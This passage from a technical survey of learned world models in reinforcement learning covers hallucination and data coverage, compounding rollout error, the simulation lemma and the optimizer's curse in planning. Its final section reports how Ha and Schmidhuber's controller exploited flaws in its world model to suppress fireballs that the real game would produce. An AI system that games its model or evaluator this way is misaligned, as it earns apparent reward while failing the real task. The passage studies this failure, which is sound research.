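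Go-Right is contrived, and the damage depends partly on the lookup table. If the table had treated one third as on, the model would have predicted the prize at every arrival, and the error would have made going right look better than it was. But averaging also occurs in other problems. Porcher and colleagues tested it on short videos of a square and a ball in a box. At each wall, a shape either bounced normally or reversed its direction, with equal probability, so they could list every possible future. They scored each prediction by its distance from the nearest one. A network that predicted a single future scored 15.7, and DINO-WM scored 16.1. Their own model, which has the same architecture as the first network but samples futures, scored 4.35. The real future frames scored 1.01, which is the error of the measuring procedure itself. An earlier sampling model scored 14.5, so sampling does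 not guarantee accurate predictions.

### Hidden objects and small networks

The world outside the camera's view is also hidden state. *EpicWorldModel* (2026) gives the example of a robot in a kitchen. If the fridge stood to the robot's right in the training data, a model that predicts a single future will show a fridge whenever the robot turns right, even if this kitchen has it on the left. Better coverage would help a little, because recordings from many kitchens would teach the model that the fridge can be on either side, but only an earlier look around this kitchen can show where it is.

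The model then has to remember what it saw. *Tracking Is Not Permanence* (2026) tested whether the internal states of video models still represent a ball after it goes out of sight. For V-JEPA 2, a network that learns by filling in hidden parts of videos, the estimated probability that the ball was present fell from 0.83 at the first step of the test to 0.05 at the second. For a version trained with masks that hide a region for only part of the clip, the probability was still 0.80 at the sixth step. The training objective therefore affects what a model retains, as do the data and the length of its memory.

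The evidence on capacity is more mixed. Talvitie and colleagues deliberately kept some models small, including neural networks with only 8 units in the first layer, for a task in which an agent swings up a two-jointed arm. Agents that trusted these models without any check did worse than Q-learning. In larger systems, the effect of extra capacity depends on where it is added. Porcher and colleagues found that increasing their network from 2 to 8 layers did not improve object detection in predicted driving scenes. Widening its output layers helped, up to 1,024 units, and narrow output layers did much worse. They conclude that these layers should be at least as wide as the features they predict, which have 384 numbers per patch.

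Prediction errors may also come from the choice of latent state. *Cloning Deterministic Worlds* (2025) examines long rollouts in two fixed mazes and a fixed Minecraft world, where each starting state and sequence of actions has exactly one correct future, so randomness can't cause the errors. It argues that the geometry of the latent space is critical over long horizons, and its method changes how the model represents images while leaving the dynamics model unchanged.

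### When a small object matters most

Losses on images usually weight every pixel equally. Suppose a white ball covers 4 of the 4,096 pixels in a 64 by 64 image and the rest is black, with white as 1 and black as 0. A model that leaves out the ball has a total squared error of 4, while a model that draws the ball perfectly but makes the background 0.05 too bright has an error of about 10. Training on squared error therefore favours the model without the ball, even though that model is useless for playing a ball game.

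Islam and Huber (2026), in *TaskSense*, argue that standard benchmarks hide this problem because their backgrounds are still and the objects that matter fill much of the image. Their system learns which parts of the image to keep and reconstructs only those. It matched DreamerV3 on ordinary control tasks and beat it when they added visual distractions. Small size alone may not do much harm. *StarWM* (2026) reports that when the simulated body took up a quarter of its usual area in the image and backgrounds were clean, DreamerV3 and the StarWM model each earned about the same returns as at normal size.

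A more direct test comes from the video game Pong, where returns run from −21 to 21. Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*, trained five published world models on the same 100,000 recorded steps, with and without an extra loss on the ball:

$$L_{\text{ball}} = \frac{\sum_p m_p\,(x_p - \hat{x}_p)^2}{\max\big(1, \sum_p m_p\big)}$$

Here $x_p$ and $\hat{x}_p$ are the real and predicted values of pixel $p$, and $m_p$ is 1 on the ball and 0 elsewhere. The formula divides by the number of ball pixels, so the ball's size doesn't affect how much it counts. The researchers then trained a new policy on images from each finished model and tested it in the real game.

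| World model | Return without the ball loss | Return with the ball loss |
|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | −19.2 | −13.4 |
| DIAMOND | −9.6 | −1.0 |
| TWISTER | −20.3 | −8.3 |
| Simulus | −16.8 | −5.1 |
| STORM | −21.0 | −21.0 |

Both columns used the same data, so gaps in coverage can't account for the difference. The size of the gain is less certain. Lu and colleagues tried three weights for the ball loss and kept the one that did best on this same test, which inflates the measured gain. With weights ten times smaller or larger, DreamerV3's policy got the minimum score. The ball loss did not help STORM, whose main fault was that its predicted game responded poorly to the player's actions.

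The training data also mattered. When the researchers switched to recordings collected by a different agent, Simulus rose from −16.8 to 1.0 without any ball loss, a bigger gain than the ball loss had brought. DIAMOND fell from −9.6 to −19.7 with the same switch. So which dataset was better depended on the model.

### The case that coverage explains hallucination

A world model hallucinates when it predicts a future that looks plausible but differs from what the environment would do. Hansen and Wang make the strongest claim for a single cause, calling hallucination "inherently a data coverage issue".

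To study it, they built a dataset of 65,600 recordings (427 hours of video) from 210 simulated control tasks, ranging from walking figures and robot arms to arcade games. Every recording includes the actions and rewards, and every task has a running simulator. They trained their 350-million-parameter version of Dreamer 4 on 200 of the tasks and held back the other 10. They found three types of failure, each at a different stage of the model.

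- **Perceptual.** The tokenizer, which compresses and reconstructs frames, already gets the current image wrong. Given a maze it has never seen, it may put the agent and goal in the right places but draw the walls of a maze from the training data.
- **Action-ignoring.** The predicted video looks believable but hardly depends on the action. The test is to shuffle the actions among the examples in a batch. Hansen and Wang count the actions as ignored if the prediction error rises by less than 10%.
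- **Scene-diverging.** Over a rollout, something impossible happens, such as a Pong ball jumping back into play after a point. They count a rollout as divergent if it is no closer to the real video than the last real frame repeated over and over.

They also developed three detectors, which need no labels and no extra training. The first takes the predicted latent state $\hat{z}$, decodes it into an image, encodes that image again and measures how far the result has moved:

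$$u_r = \big\lVert \hat{z} - \mathrm{Encode}(\mathrm{Decode}(\hat{z})) \big\rVert$$

A predicted scene unlike anything the tokenizer can represent will not survive the round trip. The flow-instability detector uses the fact that the model generates a frame by cleaning up noise in several steps. It measures how much the estimate of the clean frame, $\hat{x}_1$, changes from one step to the next, averaged over the set $S$ of later steps:

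$$u_f = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{k \in S} \big\lVert \hat{x}_1^{(k+1)} - \hat{x}_1^{(k)} \big\rVert$$

If the past frames and the action say little about what comes next, the estimate keeps changing. The inter-seed detector generates the next frame $N$ times, from the same past and action but different starting noise, and measures how far the results $\hat{z}^{(n)}$ spread around their mean $\bar{z}$:

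$$u_s = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \big\lVert \hat{z}^{(n)} - \bar{z} \big\rVert^2$$

All three rise when a lot is moving, so Hansen and Wang divide each by $m$, the typical change in the latent state from one step to the next.

The score for rollout quality is the rollout's peak signal-to-noise ratio minus the ratio for repeating the last real frame. This ratio measures squared pixel error on a logarithmic scale, where a gain of 10 decibels means a tenth of the error. On 9,000 sequences that the model had not trained on, each detector had a rank correlation of about −0.80 with this score. Rank correlation compares only the order of the values, so the sequences with the highest detector readings tended to have the worst rollouts.

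The dataset has the same number of episodes for each of the 200 training tasks, but episodes last from 25 to 1,000 steps, so sampling frames at random shows the model some tasks 40 times as often as others. To test whether this uneven coverage causes prediction errors, Hansen and Wang trained the tokenizer, the dynamics model or both for another 30,000 steps, sampling evenly across tasks. When only one of the two got even sampling, the other trained for the same number of steps with random frame sampling. The table gives the average change from the original model.

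| Measure | Even sampling for the tokenizer | Even sampling for the dynamics model | Even sampling for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of reconstructed images (dB) | +0.46 | −0.01 | +0.44 |
| Sensitivity to shuffled actions (error ratio) | +0.02 | +0.27 | +0.29 |
| Rollout quality (dB) | +0.42 | +0.68 | +0.88 |

Images improved only when the tokenizer received more evenly distributed data, and sensitivity to actions improved almost only when the dynamics model received such data. This is consistent with each stage having its own coverage gaps.

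### How far the evidence supports the claim

The detectors' correlation of 0.80 with rollout quality shows that they work, but it doesn't show that coverage is the reason, because neither the detectors nor rollout quality measures coverage. The correlation may also come partly from how the detectors are calculated. Dividing by motion raises their readings in scenes where little moves, which are also the scenes where a repeated frame is hardest to beat.

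Hansen and Wang found that motion picked out the tasks with divergent rollouts much better than the number of training frames did. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect predictor scores 1, motion alone scored 0.927, about the same as their detectors (0.919 to 0.939), while the number of training frames for a task scored 0.534. Frame counts are a crude measure of how much training data covers a task, since a thousand nearly identical frames cover very little. Distance to the nearest neighbours, a more local measure of unfamiliarity, scored 0.731. The detectors had a clearer lead over motion in picking out tasks where the model ignored actions, scoring at least 0.868 against 0.803.

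The inter-seed detector can also flag randomness in the environment as model error. Hansen and Wang interpret the spread between samples as epistemic uncertainty, but a model that has perfectly learned a coin toss would also produce two different futures from different noise. Talvitie and colleagues found the opposite problem in Go-Right, where adding indicator lights reduced the spread in their model's estimates of return although the model was just as wrong.

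The intervention is better evidence than the correlation because it changed the data but not the architecture. Its effect was modest, a gain of 0.88 dB, or about 18% less squared pixel error. By comparison, the original model beat the repeated frame by about 3 dB after 30,000 further training steps for its dynamics. Some of the 0.88 dB may come from the extra training steps. If the effects in the table are additive, ordinary sampling for the same number of steps would have gained 0.22 dB, leaving 0.66 dB for the even sampling.

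On the 10 held-back tasks, sampling the training data evenly made almost no difference. Rollouts were 12.4 dB worse than a repeated frame before the change and 12.5 dB worse after it. Poor coverage could still be the cause, because resampling can't add situations that the dataset lacks. Training on new recordings from those tasks brought a large gain, which is strong evidence that poor coverage was the problem there.

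A comparison of tokenizers supports the same conclusion. Hansen and Wang's tokenizer reconstructed images at 38.3 dB on familiar tasks but only 17.3 dB on the held-back tasks. The tokenizer of Wan 2.1, a video generator trained on a far larger dataset, reached 36.6 dB on the held-back tasks. The two tokenizers are similar in size and compress a frame into the same number of values, so the variety of the training data is the most likely explanation for the gap.

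Poor data coverage is therefore a major cause of these errors, and probably the main one when a model meets an unfamiliar task. But calling the errors "inherently" a coverage problem goes too far. Hansen and Wang trained at only one scale, so they can't say how much a larger network would have helped. They also acknowledge that they did not test sensor noise or partial observability, which a real robot would face. Go-Right is a direct counterexample, since planning fails there even with the least-squares model that unlimited data would produce. The Pong results are another, because changing the loss improved four models trained on the same data.

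The paper also measures quality by counting pixels. A rollout in which the Pong ball vanishes is penalized very little, so errors caused by the pixel-counting loss would hardly show up in the results. The paper's softer claim that hallucination is "to a large extent" a coverage problem fits the evidence better.

### Errors concentrate in a few places

Averaging the error over the whole image can also hide where a prediction is wrong. *MEND* (Alrasheed, Yazdan Parast and colleagues, 2026) examined the errors patch by patch in the published DINO-WM models for two navigation tasks, a room with a wall and a maze.

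The researchers trained a separate network to find the suspicious patches, using real pairs of successive states. They added noise to the second state of each pair, and the network learned which way to move each patch to get back to a plausible successor. When the network is applied to a prediction from the world model, its output shows how far each patch is from anything that could follow the current state. The network never receives the action or any labels marking which predictions are wrong.

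The most suspicious fifth of the patches contained about a third of the total error in predictions one step ahead, and over 80% deep into rollouts, where errors have grown. By then, the predicted agent in the maze had drifted into a part of the maze that the agent never visits, though the image as a whole still looked normal.

The result may be partly due to the choice of tasks. Almost nothing moves in these scenes except the agent, so if the model puts the agent in the wrong place, the errors will be in the patches where the agent should be and those where the model put it, while the walls will still be correct. A moving camera or a pile of objects would probably spread the errors more widely.

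The network scored 0.80 in the room with a wall and 0.69 in the maze at separating good predictions from bad ones. At finding the bad patches, it scored 0.71 in the room and 0.87 in the maze. Guessing scores 0.5 on both tasks. Moving the patches in the direction the network indicated cut one-step error by only 6.4% in the room and 3.0% in the maze. Alrasheed and colleagues attribute the small gains to errors that produce a different but possible state. For example, if the model predicts the agent one step to the left of its true position, every patch may look plausible, and nothing in the picture shows that the prediction is wrong.

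## How do errors grow when a model predicts many steps ahead?

If a model predicts that the agent will be one step to the left of where it ends up, the next camera image corrects the mistake. During a rollout, the model gets no new images, so the mistake carries over into every later prediction, and each of those adds its own error. Researchers call this compounding error.

Ordinary training does not prepare a model to work from its own predictions. In teacher forcing, the standard procedure, every input comes from a recording. The model predicts step 2 from the real state at step 1, then predicts step 3 from the real state at step 2. During planning, the real state at step 2 doesn't exist yet, so the model has to predict step 3 from its own prediction of step 2. *CARE-WM* (2026), which presents a training method for planners such as LeWorldModel, suggests that this mismatch is a key source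 of rollout error.

If the model predicts the pusher 3 millimetres too far along the crossbar of the T, its next prediction will be wrong even if it makes no new error, because a real push from there would turn the block more. The predicted scene may also never occur in the recordings, for example if it shows the pusher slightly inside the block. The model wasn't trained on such scenes, so its next error is likely to be larger than usual.

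A short proof in *Predictive but Not Plannable* (2026) shows how much damage the wrong starting place can do. Let $e_k$ be the distance between the predicted and the true latent state after $k$ steps. Let $\epsilon$ be the largest error the model makes in a single step, and $L$ the largest factor by which one step of the model can stretch the distance between two states. Each step stretches the old error and adds a new one:

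$$e_{k+1} \le L\,e_k + \epsilon, \qquad\text{so}\qquad e_K \le \epsilon\,(1 + L + L^2 + \dots + L^{K-1}).$$

If $\epsilon$ is 1 millimetre and the rollout has 30 steps, the error can reach 30 millimetres when $L = 1$. When $L = 0.9$, it stays below 10 millimetres, because each step shrinks the old errors. When $L = 1.1$, it can reach 164 millimetres. Using a round tip to push a block is probably closer to the $L = 1.1$ case, since a push slightly off centre turns the block, which moves the contact point further off centre.

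The formula assumes that $\epsilon$ holds for every state along the rollout. Developers normally measure one-step error on recorded states, so the true $\epsilon$ may be larger once the rollout drifts away from the data.

In *When to Trust Your Model*, Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019) recorded 450 steps of a simulated one-legged robot hopping, then ran the same actions through a learned model 1,000 times. The predictions spread further apart as each run went on, and the regular hopping motion gradually disappeared.

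### The simulation lemma

The simulation lemma gives an upper limit on how far these errors can distort an agent's estimate of the return. Kearns and Singh proved the original version in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (2002) to work out how often an agent must visit a state before it can rely on its statistics for that state. Their version assumes a limit on the error in each transition probability and covers a fixed number of steps. Researchers now usually quote a simpler form.

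Suppose the policy is fixed and the model uses the true rewards, which lie between 0 and 1. Let $V(s)$ be the policy's true expected return from state $s$, and $\hat V(s)$ the return that the model predicts. Suppose also that in every state, the model's probabilities for the next state differ from the real ones by at most $d$ in total variation, so the model puts at most a fraction $d$ of the probability on the wrong states. For example, if a push spins the block 30% of the time and slides it otherwise, and the model predicts a 31% chance of spinning, the difference for that push is 0.01.

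1. The value of a state is the reward now plus $\gamma$ times the average value of the next state. The rewards are the same in the model and in reality, so they cancel.
2. The remaining gap has two parts. The model averages over slightly wrong next states, and it also misjudges the value of those states:

$$V(s) - \hat V(s) = \gamma\sum_{s'}\big(P - \hat P\big)(s'\mid s)\,V(s') \;+\; \gamma\sum_{s'}\hat P(s'\mid s)\,\big(V(s') - \hat V(s')\big)$$

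3. Every value lies between 0 and $1/(1-\gamma)$. Moving a fraction $d$ of the probability to the wrong states can therefore change the average by at most $d/(1-\gamma)$.
4. Let $\Delta$ be the largest gap at any state. The misjudged values then contribute at most $\gamma\Delta$, which gives $\Delta \le \gamma d/(1-\gamma) + \gamma\Delta$.
5. Solving for $\Delta$ gives

$$\Delta \le \frac{\gamma d}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

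The two factors of $1/(1-\gamma)$ reflect how much return a single wrong step can lose and how many steps can go wrong. For $\gamma = 0.99$ and $d = 0.01$, the bound is $0.99 \times 0.01 / 0.0001 = 99$. The return can't exceed 100, so the bound guarantees almost nothing even for a model that is 99% right at every step.

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, showed that part of the problem lies in the derivation. It lets the model misplace a fresh 1% of the probability at every step, on top of everything it has already misplaced. After 150 steps, that would amount to 150% of the probability, which is impossible. Lobel and Parr instead tracked the overlap, the share of probability on which the model and reality still agree. At least a fraction $1-d$ of it survives each step, so after $t$ steps the overlap is at least $(1-d)^t$. With $d = 0.01$, that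 is 37% after 100 steps. Adding up the discounted disagreement gives

$$\Delta \le \sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\big(1 - (1-d)^t\big) = \frac{\gamma d}{(1-\gamma)\,\big(1-\gamma(1-d)\big)}.$$

The limit for the same example is now 49.7. Lobel and Parr use a distance twice as large as $d$ in both formulas, but their versions are equivalent to the ones here.

| Discount factor $\gamma$ | Error per step $d$ | Largest possible return | Original limit | Tight limit |
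|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 10 | 0.9 | 0.83 |
| 0.99 | 0.001 | 100 | 9.9 | 9.0 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 100 | 99 | 49.7 |
| 0.99 | 0.05 | 100 | 495 | 83.2 |

Lobel and Parr found a case that reaches the limit exactly, so no general formula can give a tighter limit. In the real environment, the agent stays in a state that gives a reward of 1 at every step, for a return of 100. In the model, the agent has a 1% chance per step of moving to a state that gives no reward and that it can't leave, so the model predicts a return of 50.3.

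The lemma limits the difference between one policy's return in the model and its return in reality. If an agent picks the policy that looks best in the model, its real return can fall short of the best achievable by up to twice that limit. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) uses the tight version to calculate how far ahead an agent can plan before a model could badly misrank two policies.

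### Why the limit overstates typical errors

The case that reaches the limit is extreme. Every error sends the agent from the best state to the worst one, and the agent never recovers. Most errors are less harmful, as an exact version of the lemma shows. Jamieson presents it in lecture slides for a University of Washington course on reinforcement learning:

$$Q^\pi - \hat Q^\pi = \gamma\,(I - \gamma \hat P^\pi)^{-1}(P - \hat P)\,V^\pi$$

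Here $Q^\pi$ is the expected return of taking a given action and then following the policy $\pi$, and $I$ is the identity matrix. The factor $(P - \hat P)V^\pi$ is the error in expected value that one wrong prediction causes. The inverse matrix adds up these errors over the situations that the policy reaches in the model, giving later ones less weight. Errors in situations the policy never reaches therefore have no effect, and neither does confusing two equally good states. An overestimate in one place can also cancel an underestimate in another. The simulation lemma accounts for none of these effects because it uses the worst error everywhere.

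Total variation also penalizes small errors heavily in models of physical scenes. If a push always leaves the block in one place and the model always predicts a spot 1 millimetre away, the two put all their probability on different states, so $d = 1$. The tight limit is then 99 out of 100, though a millimetre may hardly matter. The formula with $L$ suits such models better because it accounts for the distance between states.

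### Scarce data and the planning horizon

The limit in the table shrinks quickly as $\gamma$ falls, so an agent can benefit from planning with a smaller discount factor than the one used to evaluate it. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) showed in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* that when a model is learned from little data, planning over a shorter horizon can produce a better policy, even when that policy is evaluated with the larger discount factor.

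The planning horizon can be compared to the complexity of a statistical model. For a fixed set of rewards, we can count how many policies could be the best one under some set of transition probabilities. When the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0, only immediate reward matters, so there is just one such policy, apart from ties. The number never falls as $\gamma$ rises, and in a problem with 10 states and 2 actions, it can reach at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies. With more candidates, one is more likely to look best only because of accidents in the data.

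Their bound on the loss from planning with $\gamma$ when the real standard is $\gamma_{\text{eval}}$ makes the trade-off explicit. For rewards between 0 and 1, it is

$$\frac{\gamma_{\text{eval}} - \gamma}{(1-\gamma_{\text{eval}})(1-\gamma)} \;+\; \frac{2}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\ln\frac{2\,|S|\,|A|\,|\Pi_\gamma|}{p}},$$

which holds with probability at least $1-p$. Here $n$ is the number of times the data show each action in each state, $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions, and $|\Pi_\gamma|$ is the number of candidate policies. The left part is the cost of shortsightedness and falls to zero as $\gamma$ approaches $\gamma_{\text{eval}}$. The right part is the cost of an inaccurate model, which rises with $\gamma$ and falls with more data.

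The bound is too loose to help choose a planning discount factor. With $\gamma_{\text{eval}} = 0.99$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, the shortsightedness part alone is 90 out of a possible 100. Jiang and colleagues also ran experiments on 1,000 random problems with 10 states and 2 actions. They estimated models from 5 to 50 short recordings of random behaviour, planned with various discount factors, and scored every policy in the real problem with a discount factor of 0.99. In a typical problem, the loss fell and then rose as the planning discount factor increased. The best planning discount factor grew with the amount of data, but with 50 recordings it still averaged well below 0.99.

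An agent can't run this comparison without knowing the real problem, so the paper also tested cross-validation. This method split the data into three parts, planned using two of them, and evaluated the policy with a model estimated from the third. It did nearly as well as the best fixed discount factor for each amount of data. An intermediate depth also worked best for a tree search with an accurate simulator but a limited number of rollouts.

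When a planner is given a goal image, a rollout that stops long before the goal gives little information about which plan will get there. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026) compares rollouts of 5 and 30 steps. The planner either received only the first image, a condition called pure imagination, or planned again from a new image after every step.

| Rollout length | Success with only the first image | Success with replanning after every step |
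|---|---|---|
| 5 steps | 23% | 30% |
| 30 steps | 36% | 52% |

Longer rollouts did better in both conditions, although they gave errors more steps to grow and took six times as much rollout computation. Replanning from a new image removes the accumulated error, but it raised the success rate of short rollouts by only 7 percentage points, so accumulated error was not their main problem. It raised the success rate of long rollouts, where errors had more time to build up, by 16 points, but they still failed in nearly half of the episodes.

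### Short rollouts from real states

Imagination training can use short rollouts and still account for distant rewards. Model-based policy optimization (MBPO), introduced by Janner and colleagues, branches rollouts from states in the agent's real experience. It runs the current policy in the model for a few steps from each state and trains the policy on the results. Branches can start at any point in a task, so a 1,000-step task does not require a 1,000-step rollout. A critic estimates the return after each branch ends.

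Janner and colleagues first tried to justify short model rollouts from real states with a worst-case bound. The real states come from an older policy, so they are slightly out of date. Each step of a rollout under the new policy reduces the error from this mismatch but adds model error. In this bound, the added error is always at least twice the reduction, so the best rollout length is zero, which means not using the model at all.

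That bound assumes the model gets steadily worse as the policy moves away from the data-collecting policy. Janner and colleagues measured this effect and found that it weakened as the model was trained on more data. If the bound uses the model's actual error under the new policy, the first model step improves the bound whenever that error is smaller than the change in the policy, with both measured in total variation.

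MBPO worked well in simulated control tasks, where the model predicted joint positions and velocities, not images. On Ant, a four-legged robot, it performed as well after 300,000 real steps as SAC, the model-free method it builds on, did after 3 million. Giving SAC as many training updates per real step as MBPO, but no model data, improved it only slightly. Janner and colleagues also varied the rollout length on the one-legged Hopper. Increasing it from 1 to 15 steps during training worked best, which fits the finding that more data supports a longer horizon. A fixed length of 1 kept much of the benefit. The model was accurate enough for 200-step rollouts, but these trained a worse policy than shorter ones, and with 500-step rollouts the agent could not learn effectively.

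The right rollout length probably differs from state to state, since a model may predict a pusher's free motion well but contact poorly. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) extends MBPO by estimating where the model is reliable and adapting the rollouts to match. According to *A Contraction Approach to Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020), branching greatly reduces the error in predicted return, but a policy trained on very short branches that count only immediate reward will ignore the future. MBPO's critic prevents this only to the extent that its value estimates are accurate.

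### Training on the model's own predictions

Another approach is to make training resemble planning. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) gives a typical recipe, which adds a rollout loss to the teacher-forcing loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{w_1}{T-1}\sum_{k=1}^{T-1}\lVert \hat z_{k+1} - z_{k+1}\rVert_1 \;+\; w_2\sum_{j=2}^{T-1}\lVert F(a_{1:j};\, z_1) - z_{j+1}\rVert_1$$

The sum on the left compares each one-step prediction $\hat z_{k+1}$, made from real latent states, with the real next state $z_{k+1}$. In the sum on the right, the model $F$ receives only the first real state $z_1$ and the actions $a_1$ to $a_j$, and reaches step $j+1$ by using each prediction as input for the next. The weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ set how much each sum counts. *FeelWorld* (2026), a model that combines camera images with touch, also adds random noise to its inputs during training. The noise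 is about as large as the errors the model makes in use, so the model learns to predict from slightly wrong states.

*CARE-WM* reports that its version lowered rollout error at every length tested on all four tasks and raised planning success on five. This version also changes how the latent states avoid collapse, so the planning gains reflect both changes.

*Beyond One-Step Accuracy* (2026) shows why optimizing one-step error alone is a poor choice. In four environments, including Push-T, a new model called SALT planned better than LeWorldModel even though its one-step error was 1.48 to 2.19 times as large. For a given action, SALT's next latent state is a linear function of the current one plus a constant, so a step transforms a small error in the same way whatever the current state. Training on rollouts raised SALT's average success further. The size of the rollout error did not fully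 explain the planning gap either, so how later steps transform an error seems to matter too, as the factor $L$ would suggest.

### Predicting a whole segment at once

A model can avoid compounding its errors by never using its own predictions as input. Asadi, Kim and colleagues (2019) proposed such a model in *Combating the Compounding-Error Problem with a Multi-step Model*. It takes a state and a sequence of actions and directly outputs the resulting state. They found that it led to better action choices than a one-step model. DINO-WM reduces this feedback by predicting five steps at a time on Push-T, so a 30-step plan feeds a prediction back only five times.

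The drawback of predicting several steps at once is that the model needs more data than a one-step model. If a robot can choose from 10 distinct pushes, a one-step model has to learn the effects of those 10, while a six-step model has to predict the results of a million possible sequences. *Least-Squares Multi-Step Koopman Operator Learning for Model Predictive Control* (2026) finds the same trade-off in a method that fits linear equations to features of the state. Fitting the whole horizon at once improved predictions, but each recorded trajectory then supplied only about one training example.

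Somalwar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Efficiency of Single- and Multi-step Models for Forecasting and Control*, worked out when this trade is worthwhile. They studied linear systems with random disturbances and compared three predictors:

- a one-step model trained on one-step errors and then rolled out
- the same kind of model trained on errors over the whole rollout
- a direct predictor with separate equations for each future step

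If the observations contain the full state, training a one-step model with the one-step loss makes the best use of data, followed by training it with the rollout loss and then by training a direct predictor. All three approach the right answer with enough data. In one test system with two state variables, one control input and a horizon of five steps, the one-step model has 6 numbers to estimate and the direct predictor has 70. Training with the rollout loss also requires estimating only 6, but its targets are noisier because they contain the random disturbances of several steps. The ranking held in simulations over 2,500 datasets, and the one-step loss often led to better control when a controller used the models.

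If the observations leave out part of the state, the ranking reverses for the error that remains with unlimited data: the direct predictor has the least, and the one-step model trained on one-step errors has the most. In one example, the predictor receives only a noisy reading of one of two state variables. The current state's influence on the real system eventually shrinks by about 10% per step. In the rolled-out one-step model, it shrinks by only 1% per step, so the present reading still affects predictions far into the future. Although the one-step model predicts the next reading as well as possible, applying it repeatedly to its own predictions does not give the best prediction ten steps ahead.

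Camera-based models are usually in the second situation, which may be one reason rollout training has helped them. The benefit should depend on how much the images leave out. Somalwar and colleagues gave their predictors only the latest observation, whereas DINO-WM uses three frames, which also show how things are moving. Their analysis also leaves out one reason for training neural networks on rollouts. A linear model of a linear system works about as well on unfamiliar states as on familiar ones, but a neural network may fail badly once its own errors have led it to states unlike its training data.

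## Why does planning favour actions that the model overrates?

A model's prediction can make a push look better than it is (an optimistic error) or worse (a pessimistic error). Over many randomly chosen pushes, the two kinds of error may well balance out. But a planner compares thousands of pushes and picks the one with the best prediction. A push can have the best prediction because it is good or because the model overrates it. Optimistic errors are therefore more common among the pushes a planner picks than among those it considers.

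### The best of many candidates

If two pushes both have a real cost of 10, and the model's prediction for each is independently equally likely to be 1 too high or 1 too low, each prediction is right on average. But the planner picks the push with the lower predicted cost. That predicted cost is 11 when both predictions are too high, which happens one time in four, and 9 otherwise, so it averages 9.5 while the real cost is 10. With ten such pushes, the lowest predicted cost is 9 in all but one of 1,024 cases.

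Jia and colleagues write the general case as

$$c(a) = c_{\text{real}}(a) + \epsilon(a).$$

Here $c(a)$ is the cost the planner computes from the predicted outcome of the plan $a$, $c_{\text{real}}(a)$ is the same cost computed from the real outcome, and $\epsilon(a)$ is the prediction error. Suppose that $N$ candidates have the same real cost and that their errors come independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $s$. The planner then picks the candidate with the most negative error. As $N$ grows, the average amount by which it overrates that candidate approaches

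$$s\sqrt{2\ln N}.$$

The formula gives about $3.4s$ for the 300 candidates in one round of CEM and $4.3s$ for the 9,000 in a whole search. These values are a little high, as the exact averages are about $2.9s$ and $3.8s$. Thirty times as many candidates add only about one $s$. Decision analysts call this tendency to overrate the chosen option the optimizer's curse.

Overrating does no harm if the candidates are equally good. Suppose instead that their real costs vary, following a normal distribution with the same standard deviation $s$ as the errors. The lowest predicted cost among 9,000 candidates is then about $5.4s$ below the average, and on average half of that advantage is real. The planner gets a plan about $2.7s$ better than average, while the best plan in the set is about $3.8s$ better. Searching with a flawed model can still be worthwhile, but the model's estimate of the gain is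 twice the real gain. More generally, if the real costs have standard deviation $t$, error accounts for a fraction $s^2/(s^2+t^2)$ of the apparent advantage.

The damage can be greater when the model predicts some pushes more accurately than others. Suppose the recordings contain many examples of one good push, so the model correctly predicts its cost of 5. All the other candidates are unfamiliar pushes with a real cost of 8, and the model's errors on them have a standard deviation of 1. Each unfamiliar push has about a 0.13% chance of a predicted cost below 5. The chance that at least one does is 33% with 300 of them and almost 100% with 9,000, so in this example a more thorough search makes the planner more likely to choose a worse push.

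These calculations depend on several assumptions, which Jia and colleagues say don't hold for a real planner. One is that the errors average zero. If the model underestimates every cost by the same amount, the planner's choice doesn't change, so $s$ should count only the part of the error that varies between candidates. Another is that the errors are independent. A network is likely to make similar errors about similar pushes, so 9,000 similar candidates may behave like far fewer independent ones, and the overrating will be smaller than the calculated value.

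The formula also assumes that the set of candidates is fixed before the errors have any effect. CEM breaks this assumption because it draws each new batch around the best-rated candidates of the previous one, the elites. If a push became an elite because of an error, the next batch will contain more pushes like it, and they will probably share the error. Over 30 rounds, CEM can move towards actions that the model greatly overrates and that a fixed random set would rarely contain. The formula's estimate may therefore be too high or too low for CEM, and Jia and colleagues treat the formula as a hypothesis, which they test on visual planners.

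Other optimizers have the same weakness. *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* (2026) points out that developers measure prediction error on sampled inputs, while an optimizer repeatedly selects action sequences whose errors make them look better than they are. These sequences may be rare in the data, so a model with a low average error can still mislead a planner.

### The policy that put out fireballs

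Imagination training has the same problem, because it selects policies by their predicted return. The best-known case comes from a fireball-dodging game that Ha and Schmidhuber used in 2018. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100. Their training method tried many versions of a small controller inside the world model and favoured the ones that survived longest.

In Ha and Schmidhuber's early experiments, the controller learned to move so that the monsters in the model never fired during some rollouts. When a fireball did begin to form, the controller could put it out by moving, which is impossible in the real game. They point out that the controller received the model's hidden state as well as the compressed image. A human player sees only the screen, but this controller could learn to steer the model's internal memory towards states in which no fireballs appear.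 *AI Finds A Way* (2026) also describes this case.

Ha and Schmidhuber addressed this by making the model more random. The model predicts a probability distribution for the next latent state, and each rollout samples from it. A temperature setting controls how random the samples are. At a temperature near 0, the model nearly always produces its most likely future, and higher temperatures produce unlikely futures more often. Ha and Schmidhuber trained controllers at five temperatures and tested each controller in 100 real games.

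| Temperature | Average score in the model | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

A policy that moves at random scores 210 in the real game, so the two controllers with nearly perfect scores in the model did no better than chance in the real game. At temperature 0.10, the monsters in the model never fired, whatever the player did, so every policy survived and training had no basis for choosing between them. The fireball trick was different because it depended on particular movements, which training could select for.

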